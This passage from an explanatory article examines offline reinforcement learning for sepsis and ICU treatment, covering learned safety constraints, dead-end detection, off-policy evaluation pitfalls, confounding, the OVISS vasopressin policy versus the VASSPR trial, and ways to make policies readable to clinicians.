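Anwar and colleagues tested the network on simulated robots with up to 113 state variables, and the robots learned to avoid the same area as the experts. They also transferred a constraint from a four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs and to a simple moving point, and both matched expert performance. With either of two comparison methods, the agents also broke no constraints after the transfer, but they earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint, because the learned constraints forbade too much.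 Zero violations are therefore weak evidence that a learned constraint is right.

### Failure or the point of no return

Even with plenty of data, the learned constraint may include states where no failure has happened yet. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions it covers every state from which failure is unavoidable. Control engineers call this set the *backward reachable tube*, as distinct from the *failure set*, which contains only the states where failure has already happened.

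A car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, in a lane too narrow for turning. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The failure set consists of contact with the wall. If the car is 30 metres from the wall and still travelling at 20 metres per second, it is not yet in the failure set, but it will crash whatever the driver does. Drivers who never crash never reach that state, so their records contain neither it nor contact with the wall.

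The proof follows the same reasoning. Anyone who always avoids failure must also avoid every state that inevitably leads to it, so the best policies are the same whether the rule forbids the failure set or the whole tube. The records therefore cannot separate the two. An ideal classifier that compares the experts with an unconstrained policy assigns each state the cost

c(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s))

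where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube the experts' frequency is zero, which makes the cost infinite. Everywhere else it is finite, provided the experts visit every safe state at least occasionally. Real experts do not, so in practice some safe but unfamiliar states will also get a high cost.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they had calculated from the car's equations of motion, and the constraint was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one. When a vehicle can turn or stop almost at once, the tube barely extends beyond the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that tests on agile systems had given researchers the impression that the method recovers the failure set. This may also be why the constraint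 learned by Anwar and colleagues transferred so easily. They trained the network for the moving point only on position, so the constraint could not depend on speed.

The result changes what a high cost means to a reviewer. Suppose a learned constraint assigns a high cost to a mean arterial pressure of 60 combined with rising lactate. If the cost marks harm, the obvious response is to raise the pressure. If it marks the edge of the tube, staff could rarely reverse such patients' decline by that stage, and the useful response would have come hours earlier. Raising the pressure to 62 might then lower the cost without helping the patient.

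It also limits transfer. Suppose a second car has better brakes and can stop from 20 metres per second within 20 metres. A constraint learned from the first car would forbid the second to drive at that speed within 40 metres of the wall, which is safe but overcautious. Applying the second car's constraint to the first is riskier, because it permits full speed at 30 metres, where the first car can no longer stop in time. Qadri and colleagues show that retraining the policy for the less agile vehicle can solve this, since the policy then learns to brake early. An action filter that checks only the current state would let the first car drive on until it was too late. The retrained policy may be overcautious if the original vehicle was only moderately agile.

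In a hospital, the dynamics include how fast staff respond. A constraint learned in a unit where a nurse can start norepinephrine within minutes may permit states from which patients can't be saved in a unit where it takes an hour. The same problem can arise within one hospital, because doctors can adjust a dose at any moment, while a policy like the AI Clinician's chooses a new one every four hours. A constraint learned from the doctors could therefore be too permissive for the policy.

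### Dead ends in sepsis

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for dead ends, which they define as states from which the patient will die whatever the treatment. Their method learns from recorded deaths and recoveries, so it doesn't have to assume that doctors avoid what is dangerous.

It trains two networks. One receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If Q_D is this network's ideal value, then −Q_D is the probability that the patient dies after a given treatment even with the best possible care from then on. The other network receives +1 for recovery and serves as a check. A policy is considered safe here if it chooses treatment a in state s with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D(s, a). If a treatment leads to death or a dead end 80% of the time, the policy should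 therefore choose it at most 20% of the time in that state.

The team used 19,611 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, with 44 variables and the familiar 25 dose combinations in four-hour steps. They kept 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors for testing. The system raises a red flag at an estimated risk of death of 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of 75%, because these thresholds separated the two groups best. By that standard:

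- 24 hours before death, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
- 48 hours before death, it placed 2.7% of non-survivors in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
- A red flag lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of non-survivors and 0.5% of survivors.

Because survivors outnumber non-survivors by more than nine to one, even low false-positive rates can make a sizable share of the flags wrong. If the 48-hour rates apply to all test patients, the system flagged about eight people who died and five who lived. Of the roughly 105 patients whose red flag lasted more than eight hours, about 13 survived, so by definition they were not in a dead end. A threshold of 25% is far from certain death, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends or using them to withhold treatment.

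The definition of death raises another problem. Fatemi and colleagues count the last recorded point of a non-survivor's stay as death, but the patient may die hours or days later. That point can be when staff disconnect life support or when a patient asks for treatment to stop. The networks may therefore be partly predicting the decision to stop treatment, and a flag that encourages staff to make that decision would make its own prediction come true.

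Fatemi and colleagues also examined 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around the time each patient was first flagged. Doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply four to eight hours before the flag, and the networks rated the treatments patients received lower than the five best of the 25 options. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that treatment may have contributed to the decline. Doctors could equally have raised the doses because they noticed the decline before it appeared in the chart.

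The team compared the flags with the notes of several patients who died, and found mentions of low blood pressure, the need for a breathing tube and comfort care. But they state that no clinicians assessed the treatments the system advised against, and that they did not test the system on data from a second hospital.

### Constraint inference on hospital records

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applied constraint inference proper to the same database. Its starting point was an existing learned policy that recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg per kg per minute in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors. The policy changed the dose by more than 0.75 in 21% of cases, compared with 2.5% for doctors.

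They also found that doctors give different doses to patients in the same current state, depending on what happened earlier. Their cost function is therefore a transformer, a neural network that takes in the whole course of treatment and assigns a weight to each step. A reviewer can use the weights to see which earlier step contributed most to a high cost.

Constraint inference needs a policy that breaks the rules, but nobody can try one on patients. Fang and colleagues instead train a model to imitate both the doctors' doses and the patients' responses, then set its target reward unrealistically high and have it generate ten steps of treatment. The cost network learns to give these generated courses a high cost and the real ones a low cost. The generated courses count as violations because they were produced to reach results that doctors did not achieve, although no one has seen them harm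 a patient.

The learned cost rose with mortality, lactate and organ-failure scores. Fang and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions, but it may instead reflect how ill the patients were, since very sick people die more often even with excellent care.

In the main safety test, the policy trained with this cost never recommended a dose above 0.75 or changed the dose by more than that. Its highest dose was 0.11. A version with a hand-written cost function also stayed within both limits, but it did so by never giving the drug, which Fang and colleagues rightly call too conservative. A maximum of 0.11 is also very low. They give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical dose range, and about half of all vasopressor doses in the AI Clinician's training data, drawn from the same database, were above 0.22. A test that counts only high doses and sudden changes cannot detect a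 policy that undertreats patients in shock.

The reported root-mean-square difference between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors' is also inconsistent with the other results. It is 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug, but a policy whose doses never exceed 0.11 can differ from the doctors' by at most 0.43. The results must come from different scales or different versions of the policy, or one of them is wrong.

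To estimate the effect on survival, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors and selected the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. Survivors made up 60.0% of that half, compared with 51.2% for the older policy. The same algorithm without the constraint reached 58.9%, so the learned constraint added about one percentage point, less than the reported margins of error. For vasopressors alone, it added nearly three points. But survivors tend to need less vasopressor, so this method favours any policy that gives very little.

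All the main experiments rely on patient records. None asks clinicians whether the states and doses with a high cost are dangerous.

### When avoidance has another explanation

Some actions are missing from the records only because there were few opportunities to take them. Suppose doctors generally choose a certain dose for 2% of patients in a similar condition. Among 20 such patients, the chance that nobody gets it is 67%, so a reviewer can infer almost nothing from its absence. Among 500 patients, the chance is about 1 in 24,000, so something must be keeping doctors from choosing it. Reviewers of a learned constraint should therefore ask how many patients could have received the forbidden treatment.

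Even when doctors really do avoid a treatment, it may not be dangerous. They may avoid it out of habit. For example, a unit may always begin with fluid because its senior doctors trained that way. Staff may also be scarce. Norepinephrine usually goes in through a central line, and if nobody is free to insert one at night, the records would show doctors holding back a drug that the patient needed. Doctors also act on information that never reaches the database. They may give little treatment to someone who has refused intensive care, and a constraint learned from such cases could withhold the same treatment from a similar patient who wants it.

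Comparing hospitals can help show whether a learned constraint reflects medical risk. If doctors avoid a dose only where few staff work at night, the constraint reflects staffing. Even if they avoid it everywhere, the reason may be habit, because hospitals share textbooks and training. Clinicians still have to find a medical reason for the limit. To do this, they need to know which doses the trained network rules out, and finding that out requires separate tests on the network.

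The assumption can fail in the other direction too, since constraint inference permits whatever doctors commonly do, including leaving very low blood pressure untreated.

### Learning without unsafe examples

Many methods need examples of a policy breaking the rules, but two papers from 2026 try to learn constraints without them. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers a constraint when an expert could get more reward by slightly changing an action but does not. The method uses safe demonstrations to learn how the system responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to the experts' actions and predicts the results. If a changed sequence has a higher predicted reward than the original, the method treats it as a violation and raises the cost of the states in that sequence.

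Zhang and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots, using 50,000 steps of expert behaviour. The new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the main earlier method, which was also given 200,000 steps from policies that might have been unsafe.

The method does not use unsafe examples. Instead, it assumes that the reward is known, that the method's own predictions hold for actions the experts did not take, and that the experts are optimal. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave the method the form of the constraint, and it had to find a boundary at −3. It estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. They link the larger error to demonstrations that fit the conditions for optimality less well.

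Papadopoulos and Vouros instead assume that a state is safe to the degree that it resembles the states in the demonstrations, and do not try to recover the constraint. The value of an action in an unfamiliar state should not exceed that of the nearest familiar one, which discourages the policy from risking unfamiliar states but still lets it learn how to return to safe ones. The method also learns by acting in its environment, so for sepsis it would need a simulator. It cannot identify a new treatment as safe if it is unlike anything doctors have done.

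The assumption that experts are optimal is especially awkward in medicine. Suppose a model predicts that starting norepinephrine four hours earlier would raise the survival of patients like the woman with pneumonia from 70% to 75%. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning would recommend the earlier start as an improvement on current practice. Zhang and colleagues' method would treat the same prediction as evidence of a hidden constraint and forbid the earlier start. Kim and colleagues assume less about their experts, requiring only that the new policy be at least as safe as they are. When they added random errors to the experts' actions, the policy still did better than the experts and stayed as safe, but the method no longer recovered the exact constraint. A hospital that learns both its policy and its constraints from the same records has to decide where doctors were respecting a real constraint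 and where they were making a mistake, but the records look the same in both cases.

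## Checking what patient records can establish about a policy

Most teams test a policy on the same kind of records they used to train it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Forty-five tested their policies only on historical records, two used a simulator, and three ran prospective human trials, one of them on insulin delivery.

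Patient records are still useful for checking a policy, and much of this checking can be done without a clinician. That part should come first, because clinicians will waste their time reviewing the policy's recommendations if its performance estimate is based on five patients or the data pair each dose with the wrong measurements.

### How many patients the estimate rests on

Because the records cannot show how untried doses would have worked, off-policy evaluation gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. In weighted importance sampling, a standard version of the method, patient *i* gets the weight

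w_i = Π π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

where the product runs over all of the patient's decisions. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose in that state, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would, according to the behaviour policy. If the new policy would choose a dose twice as often as doctors did, patients who received it count double. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average

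V = Σ w_i G_i / Σ w_i

where G_i is the patient's total discounted reward.

Many learned policies are fixed, meaning they always recommend the same dose in a given state. For these policies, the numerator is 1 if the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement gives the patient's whole record a weight of zero.

Suppose a fixed policy matches the doctors at half of all decisions, each patient has ten decisions, and matches are independent of one another. The chance that the policy matches all ten of a patient's decisions is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, so a test set of 5,000 patients would contain about five who count toward the estimate. If all five lived, the policy's value on the AI Clinician's scale would be 100, ignoring the discount. If one had died, it would be 60. With eighteen decisions, the chance of a full match falls to one in 262,144, and even the AI Clinician's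 79,073 test admissions would probably contain none.

The effective sample size expresses this problem as a number:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if they all have the same weight. Four patients with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 7 have an effective sample size of 100/52, or about 1.9, because the patient with weight 7 dominates the average. For a policy with 80% survival, the standard error is about 36 points on the value scale with an effective sample size of 5, and about 8 points with 100. The AI Clinician's reported lead over doctors was 27.6 points, which would be weak evidence with an effective sample size of 5 but fairly strong evidence with 100.

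A confidence interval does not always reveal that an estimate depends on very few patients. Teams often calculate the interval by drawing new samples from their test patients at random, with repeats. If the only five patients with any weight all survived, every sample that includes at least one of them gives a value of 100, and the interval has no width. An estimate very close to the maximum is therefore a reason to ask for the effective sample size. Festor and colleagues reported such an estimate, 99.5, for the original AI Clinician, although its cause may be different.

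In real records, agreement at one step is not independent of agreement at the next. The treatment of a patient who never needs a vasopressor can match a cautious policy eighteen times in a row. Full matches are therefore more common than the calculation suggests, but many will be easy cases, and the estimate for difficult patients may depend on one or two people with very large weights. Reviewers should ask for the effective sample size among the sickest patients as well as the overall figure.

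Fitted Q-evaluation can use a patient's records even if the doctor did not follow the policy at every step. It trains a model on every recorded step to predict the total reward a patient would collect under the new policy. But where doctors rarely gave the dose the policy recommends, the model has to extrapolate, and the method produces no weights that would show how little data supports the estimate.

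### Doses and measurements out of step

All these formulas assume that each recorded state describes what was known before the dose. Hospital records don't come in that form, because nurses measure blood pressure and change infusions at irregular times, and most research teams then sort the data into equal time intervals. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed used data processed this way, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

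Suppose the woman with pneumonia starts norepinephrine at four o'clock, when her blood pressure is 61. By five it has reached 70, and it stays there until eight. If the team averages her pressure over those four hours, the record shows that she was given norepinephrine at a pressure of about 69. The state that supposedly led to the decision then includes part of the drug's effect. A policy trained on this record learns from measurements taken after the decision, which won't be available at the bedside at four o'clock.

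The usual remedy is to shift the measurements by one step, so that the dose from four to eight is paired with the measurements from noon to four. This works for her. But another patient may be stable until five, when his pressure suddenly drops to 50 and a nurse starts norepinephrine within ten minutes. After the shift, the drug is paired with his stable measurements from before four, and the drop appears to come after the drug, as if the drug had caused it.

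This second error is common. Frost and colleagues examined records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions, looking for glucose measurements that were followed by a change in the insulin rate. Sorting the data into time intervals reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs, and longer intervals reversed a larger share. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

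To find out how much this matters, the team ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. American regulators accept the simulator as a substitute for animal studies of automated insulin delivery. The team modified it so that the time between decisions varied at random. A policy trained inside the simulator stood in for a competent clinician and produced the records. The team trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions resampled at intervals of ten minutes, two hours and four hours. One algorithm only imitated the simulated clinician, while the other two were designed to improve on it.

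In the simulator, the two algorithms that tried to improve on the clinician clearly did so when trained on the original records. When trained on records with four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original records.

On the processed records, fitted Q-evaluation predicted that policies trained on two-hour or four-hour data would earn returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the simulated clinician's, but these policies at best matched the clinician. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the original records. Setting some patients aside for testing does not prevent these overestimates, because the team processes their records in the same way. If norepinephrine appears to cause sudden drops in blood pressure in the training data, it also does in the test data, so a policy that withholds the drug appears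 to do well in both.

The effect may differ in size in sepsis. The simulator tracks fewer measurements than an intensive care unit, and its decision times were random, whereas real doctors come back sooner when a patient is unstable. But four hours is the standard interval in sepsis research, and doctors often respond to falling blood pressure within minutes. The result also fits Sun's finding that one- or two-hour steps worked better than four-hour steps.

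A reviewer can compare the original times of twenty patients' measurements and dose changes with the states and actions the program received. In an hour or two, a person can see whether the drug comes before or after the drop in pressure. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and using a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for their length. A team that has already trained a policy on four-hour steps can at least evaluate it on records with the original timing.

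### Sicker patients get different treatment

Correct timing does not remove confounding, which arises when something affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, as the unrecorded mottled skin does. Suppose that 100 patients have identical charts, but half have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation. Suppose also that early norepinephrine lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in both groups, and that doctors give it mostly to the patients with mottled skin.

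| | Treated early | Deaths | Not treated early | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Normal skin | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| What the records show | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

In the records, a treatment that saves lives appears to raise mortality by 14 percentage points. Importance weights use only the recorded state, so they cannot correct this error. A larger effective sample size would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

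Confounding can also make a rule look better than it is. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients in one intensive care unit. Doctors can add vasopressin when norepinephrine alone does not maintain blood pressure. The unit's protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg per kg per minute and to withhold it at lower doses. Mortality was 30.6% among patients whose treatment followed the protocol and 52.6% among the others, and the difference remained after adjustment for severity and several other factors.

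This is weaker support for the protocol than it appears, because a patient's condition can affect whether doctors follow it. A doctor may withhold vasopressin from a patient whose bowel is already short of blood, because the drug narrows blood vessels, and such a patient has a high risk of dying anyway. The group outside the protocol also combined 19 patients who got the drug too early with 38 who should have got it and did not, so the comparison could not show whether earlier treatment is better. De Nadal warns that the study does not establish cause and effect.

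A different problem arises if the recorded doses make little visible difference to how patients fare. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested for this problem in 33,779 patients with sepsis from two American databases. They trained 81 neural networks to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some networks received the patient's condition and the doses of fluid and vasopressor given during that time. For others, the team replaced every dose with the average to remove the dose information.

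The networks that received the doses predicted hardly any better than those that did not. It also made little difference when the team then shuffled the doses among patients or removed them. The error changed by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the scores and 0.1 for the third.

Park and colleagues could not predict the doses well from the patient's condition, especially for fluid. Doctors did vary their treatment of similar patients, so uniform treatment does not explain the result. The variation barely showed in the severity scores, perhaps because a range of doses works about equally well. The networks may also have failed to use the dose information, or the method of filling in missing measurements may have smoothed away real differences.

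A policy can learn which dose is better only if the data show that doses differ in their effects. If the data show almost no difference, the dose with the highest estimated value may be the one whose patients did better by chance. The AI Clinician's lead of 27.6 points corresponds to roughly 14 percentage points of survival, which is hard to reconcile with doses that barely affect a patient's course over 18 hours. Both could be true, because death is a different outcome from a severity score and a few critical decisions could matter a great deal. Shuffling the doses and retraining the predictor is still a useful test before anyone discusses individual recommendations. If the predictor does as well with shuffled doses as with real ones, the team should explain where the policy's advantage comes from.

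### A learned policy for vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) is a good case for applying these checks. It used larger and more varied data than most work in this field and reported several tests that weaken its own result.

The team trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. All were in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, and were already receiving norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy decided whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose. The main evaluation used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

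| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy differs from doctors most in how many patients would get the drug. Their median start times are an hour apart, and in the Boston data the policy would have started the drug slightly later than doctors did.

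Weighted importance sampling put the policy's reward 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. The article's main text gives no effective sample size, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the number of full matches. Doctors started vasopressin in 3,186 patients. The policy recommended the drug and doctors gave it in 2,362 patients, but both chose the same hour in only 338 of them. If these figures all describe the 10,217 outside patients, another 509 had neither a recommendation nor the drug, which makes 847 full matches, or 8%. This is far better than one in 1,000, mainly because starting a drug is a single event, but the effective sample size could be much smaller than 847 if the weights were very unequal. In the 628 patients held back from the California hospitals, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so those data could not show whether the policy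 was better or worse than the doctors.

The reward's design also favours vasopressin to some extent. The drug raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and both changes earn points whether or not the patient lives longer. However, the policy did better even on the mortality part of the reward alone, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

A second analysis looked directly at deaths in hospital. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* described this as a 19% reduction compared with usual care, but everyone in the study received usual care. The analysis compared care that happened to agree with the policy against care that did not,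 much as de Nadal's study compared patients inside and outside a protocol.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result away. This number, the E-value, is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio serves as an approximate risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, which inverts to 1.11, and E comes to 1.46. So a hidden factor could account for the whole association if it made both agreement with the policy and survival about 1.46 times as likely. For the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, the same formula gives only about 1.27. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Either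 might reach that strength.

The team also looked for associations that should not exist. For example, they tested whether agreement with the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. The association was not statistically significant, but the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. That interval includes a bias as large as the main result, so the test gives only weak reassurance.

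Other choices affected the result more. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps, weighted all parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. If giving vasopressin at the recommended moment prevents deaths, changing the step from one hour to two should not matter much, unless the benefit depends on exact timing or the longer step distorted the data in the way the insulin study describes.

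Clinicians had reason to doubt the OVISS benefit before any trial of the policy reported. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read studies of artificial intelligence, judged the benefit larger than expected and advised caution. It noted that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, but also cited subgroup findings that timing might matter. *Early vasopressin administration in septic shock* summarises a review in which observational studies linked an early start to lower mortality, while randomised trials found only a reduced need for kidney replacement therapy.

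### The trial of earlier vasopressin

*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported from Salt Lake City on a randomised trial in JAMA, in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. This is almost certainly the VASSPR trial, because the place, question and timing all match. Intermountain Health, which runs hospitals in Utah and Idaho, sponsored VASSPR and registered it in January 2024 (NCT06217562).

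*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Thirteen hospitals alternated each month between two strategies, with the starting order decided at random. Under one strategy, nurses were to add vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or equivalent drugs reached 0.1 µg per kg per minute, and under the other they were to wait until it reached 0.4. A patient's month of arrival determined the strategy, so patients with mottled skin or an undrained abscess should have been about equally common under both.

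| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals | Randomised trial in 13 hospitals, planned for 2,050 patients |
| Comparison | Care that agreed or disagreed with a learned policy | Vasopressin at a threshold of 0.1 or 0.4 µg per kg per minute |
| Main outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 28 days |
| Result | Odds ratio 0.81 when care agreed with the policy | No improvement with the lower threshold |

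The trial tested a dose threshold, not the learned policy, which also takes account of the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, lactate and other measurements. Half of the policy's recommendations to start came at norepinephrine doses between 0.08 and 0.45, a range that includes both thresholds. The policy would have waited beyond 0.1 for most patients and beyond 0.4 for about a quarter. A supporter of the policy can therefore argue that the right moment differs between patients and that any fixed threshold misses it. OVISS found that three simpler rules were associated with worse survival, though none of them used a threshold as low as 0.1.

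The trial does count against a broader conclusion that some readers drew from OVISS, that outcomes improve when vasopressin starts earlier. The intensive care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study showed this, though it did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians. VASSPR tested something close to that conclusion. The trial also makes it less likely that the policy would help patients, since much of the change it would make is to give more of them vasopressin, often at lower norepinephrine doses.

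The trial may be too small to detect the drop in mortality that the OVISS odds ratio implies. Peltan and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 33.0% to 27.6%. They expected about 30% of patients, whom the choice of threshold could not affect directly, never to reach a dose of 0.1. They assumed that 40% of the rest would die under the higher threshold. Applying the OVISS odds ratio would lower that to about 35%, a drop of about 3.5 points across the whole trial. This conversion is rough, because the odds ratio describes agreement in each hour, not a whole strategy. But with 2,050 patients, the trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference that small. Anyone using the trial to judge OVISS should therefore check whether the confidence interval for the difference in mortality excludes a 3.5-point drop.

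Doctors could also depart from the assigned strategy. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, an entry in a database of trials designed to resemble everyday care, classifies the intervention as a change in professional behaviour. If many doctors ignored the threshold, patients in the two groups would have received similar treatment, and a real effect of the drug could have gone undetected. The share of patients who got vasopressin under each strategy, and the norepinephrine dose at which it began, show how much the treatment patients received differed between the groups.

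### From records to silent running to trials

Given these limits, the first step is to check the timing of the data, the effective sample size and the effect of shuffling the doses, since these checks take little work and can end a project early. Off-policy evaluation comes next. It can give grounds for rejecting a policy that looks bad or that the data barely cover, but a good result mainly justifies further testing. Where a realistic simulator exists, as it does for insulin, researchers can use it to see how a policy behaves when its own doses determine what happens next.

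Silent running, the "shadow mode" planned for the AI Clinician, then tests the policy on live data and can reveal faults that testing on old records can miss. For example, a laboratory may record a lactate result under the time the blood sample was taken, although doctors only received it an hour later. The old records make the result available to the policy immediately, but on the ward the policy has to work without it during that hour. The team can also count how often the policy's recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions, check whether they change erratically when a sensor slips, and see which ones the action filter blocks.

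Silent running, though, adds little evidence about survival beyond newer records. Patients still receive the doses their doctors choose, so estimating what would have happened under the policy still requires importance weights and is still limited by the small effective sample size and by unrecorded signs such as mottled skin. The length of a silent run therefore matters less than whether it covers night shifts, different units and enough very sick patients to expose practical faults.

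Only a trial that assigns the policy's advice at random can show whether patients do better with it. Hospitals could alternate by month, as in VASSPR, between ordinary care and care with the policy's recommendations. The trial would then measure the combined effect of the policy and the doctors who accept or reject its advice, which is what a hospital would be introducing. Under the assumptions above, the trial would need about 5,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points. The developers may well have retrained the policy on newer data by the time the trial ends, and the hospital would then have to decide how far the result applies to the new version.

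## Reducing a policy to something clinicians can read

If a policy were readable, an experienced doctor could spot in minutes that it gives vasopressors to people who are nearly ready to leave intensive care. A trial with 5,500 patients would take much longer to reveal this. Printing out the policy is rarely enough to make it readable. The AI Clinician's table has 750 rows, each listing average values for 48 variables, so a doctor would have to read 36,000 numbers just to know which patients the recommendations apply to.

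Some methods shrink the policy until a person can read all of it. Others leave the policy unchanged and select a few patients or records for close inspection.

| Method | What clinicians read | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision regions | A short list of situations in which doctors disagree, with the policy's choice in each | The team wants a few changes to current practice and will leave the rest to doctors |
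| Trajectory inspection | Simulated courses of selected patients, next to their real notes | The team has a model of how patients respond and can still change the study |
| Influential records | The few records that move the value estimate most | An estimate looks good but may depend on a handful of measurements |
| Distilled decision tree | A tree that copies a finished neural network | A network already exists, and a simulator can show what the copy loses |
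| Policy that is readable by design | A small tree that is itself the policy | Old records are the only evidence, so nobody can show that a more complex policy does better |

### Nineteen decision regions

One way to shorten a policy for clinicians is to leave out every situation in which doctors agree. The remaining situations form *decision regions*, groups of similar patient states in which clinicians chose different treatments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for these regions in 15,653 intensive care stays from the Boston database, each with at least three mean arterial pressure readings below 65. They divided the first 72 hours of each stay into one-hour steps and set aside a quarter of the stays for testing. The remaining stays contained 102,844 time points with a pressure below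 65.

The team recorded only four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the doctors' choices from 123 variables, and keep the 20 most useful. Clinicians add others that they consider important.
2. Learn how similar any two patient states are.
3. For each time point, look at the neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.95. A treatment that at least 20 neighbouring patients received counts as an option. A time point with more than one option is a decision point.
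4. Group the decision points into regions. Split a region further if patients who received different treatments in it also differ too much in their condition, or if more than 20% of courses leave it and return within three hours.
5. Reduce each patient's record to the regions the patient passed through, and treat each continuous stay in a region as one decision.
6. Estimate where patients go next after each treatment, and calculate which treatment has the highest value.

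The similarity of two states x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ (w_i x_i − w_i x′_i)²)

where the sum runs over the variables. It equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Training sets the weights w_i so that similar states predict similar choices by doctors. A variable that doctors ignore therefore gets little weight, even if it affects survival. The rule about returning patients in step 4 prevents a different problem: if patients could circle back to the same region indefinitely, the program could learn to postpone death by going round in circles.

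This procedure left 19 regions. Each has four possible treatments, so the whole policy fits in one chart, next to what doctors did. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions with different rewards and scored all three on the same scale, which subtracts up to one point for low pressure at each step and another point for death.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
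| Rewarded for higher blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Rewarded for lower risk of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Rewarded for survival at 30 days | −0.30 | 705 |

Earlier attempts on the same data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred or less. The improvement comes from having fewer decisions to match. A patient who passes through a single region has to match the policy only once to count, instead of every hour.

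The estimates probably still overstate how well the learned policies perform, because the team capped the weights at their 95th percentile. The largest weights belong to patients who passed through several regions and whose doctors happened to agree with the policy each time. These patients represent others with equally long courses whose doctors disagreed with the policy at least once and who therefore get zero weight. Capping the weights underrepresents long, difficult courses, which lose the most points. Zhang and colleagues present the numbers only as a reason to have people inspect the policy.

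### What clinicians noticed in the regions

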